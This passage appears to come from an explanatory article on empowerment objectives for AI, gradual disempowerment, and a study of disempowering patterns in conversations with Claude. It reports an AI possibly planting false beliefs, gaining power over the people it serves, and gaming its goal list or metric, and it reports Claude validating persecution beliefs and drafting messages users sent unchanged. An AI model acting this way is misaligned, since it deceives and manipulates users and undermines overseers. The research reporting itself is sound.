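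Heitzig and Potham list other possible problems. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. But Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to make binding commitments, follow useful social norms and usually divide resources equally. They prove a version of the claim about commitments, but not the claim about norms.

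### What the simulation tested

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, with a robot and a simulated person on a small grid. A locked door stands between the person and their goal. The robot isn't told what the goal is, so it counts every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The experiment shows that an AI can learn from the objective in a very small world. It doesn't show that individual power works better than the earlier human-empowerment objectives, since assistants trained on those also opened doors and moved aside. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test the formula for sharing power. It also had no useless switches or pause button. The 2026 paper reports no experiments.

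### Choosing the set of goals

Individual power avoids the problem with the switches only if the list of goals leaves out the switches. If the designer counts every final state as a separate goal, the person can attain 64 goals when the switches work and five when the doors work. If we ignore the discount for delay, these are worth 6 bits and 2.32 bits, the same as the empowerment scores, so the AI chooses the switches again.

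Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. A list with fifty versions of "own a nicer car" and one of "be in good health" would give cars far more weight than health. Somebody could also manipulate the list to favour particular interests. One alternative in their appendix is to derive the goals from the states in the AI's model of the world. Nobody then has to choose the list, but the result depends on how finely the model divides the world, and trivial differences can count as goals.

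Heitzig and Potham hope to extract a reasonable list of goals from language models, which have learned a lot about what people commonly want. They also suggest that the AI could gradually give more weight to the goals a person seems to have. That would make trivial goals less important, but it would bring back some of the risk of inferring the wrong goal, which human-empowerment objectives were meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising individual power could game the choice of goals. They don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective on its own.

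### Gradual disempowerment

People can also lose influence without any AI system pursuing an empowerment objective. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a scenario called gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems become better than people at more kinds of work, including making culture, and displace them from important roles. People are then less able to keep the economy and other institutions in line with human values, and this can happen without any single step looking alarming.

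Detecting such a slow change would require a measure that researchers can calculate from records of ordinary use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose one that compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance. Suppose there are four possible goals and each interaction satisfies one of them on average, so the chance rate is 25%. If people succeed 90% of the time, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. If their success rate falls to 50%, this lower bound falls to 0.21 bits.

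The success rate has to be reported alongside the number of bits, because a success rate of 0% would give 0.42 bits, more than a rate of 50%. Consistently getting the wrong result also reveals what somebody wanted. The method needs records of which goal each person was pursuing. The researchers advise against using the score as a training reward, since a system could learn to distort it.

### Disempowerment in conversations with an assistant

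Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors named on the paper worked at Anthropic. Their definition doesn't use bits or count options. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
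- their value judgements don't reflect their own values;
- their actions don't match their values.

By this definition, a prisoner with few options can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, while a millionaire who believes in an imaginary conspiracy can be disempowered. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower someone. For example, being unable to steer by the stars doesn't disempower a person who relies on satellite navigation.

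Because a person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human reviewer's. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports severe rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

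The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the most serious cases, Claude agreed with people who believed others were persecuting them, told them their partner was abusive or toxic, or wrote complete romantic messages that they seemed to send unchanged.

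Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a person appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these people ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In another 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people may not realise what has happened or may not return to tell the assistant. The researchers also studied only one company's assistant and assessed each conversation separately.

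In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was also above average when people had adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted against their values. Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage some kinds of disempowerment. However, in a test with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

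Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, different people may have started leaving ratings, or newer models may have behaved differently.

An assistant that maximised a person's empowerment, measured in bits, could miss most of these harms. Somebody who ends a friendship because of an imaginary conspiracy has influenced events just as much as somebody who ends it for a good reason. If the AI's model of a person includes their misunderstandings, some false beliefs would lower their measured individual power, because people who misunderstand their situation are less likely to attain their goals. The measure would not capture whether an assistant had changed which goals the person pursued, because it gives every goal on the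 list the same weight.
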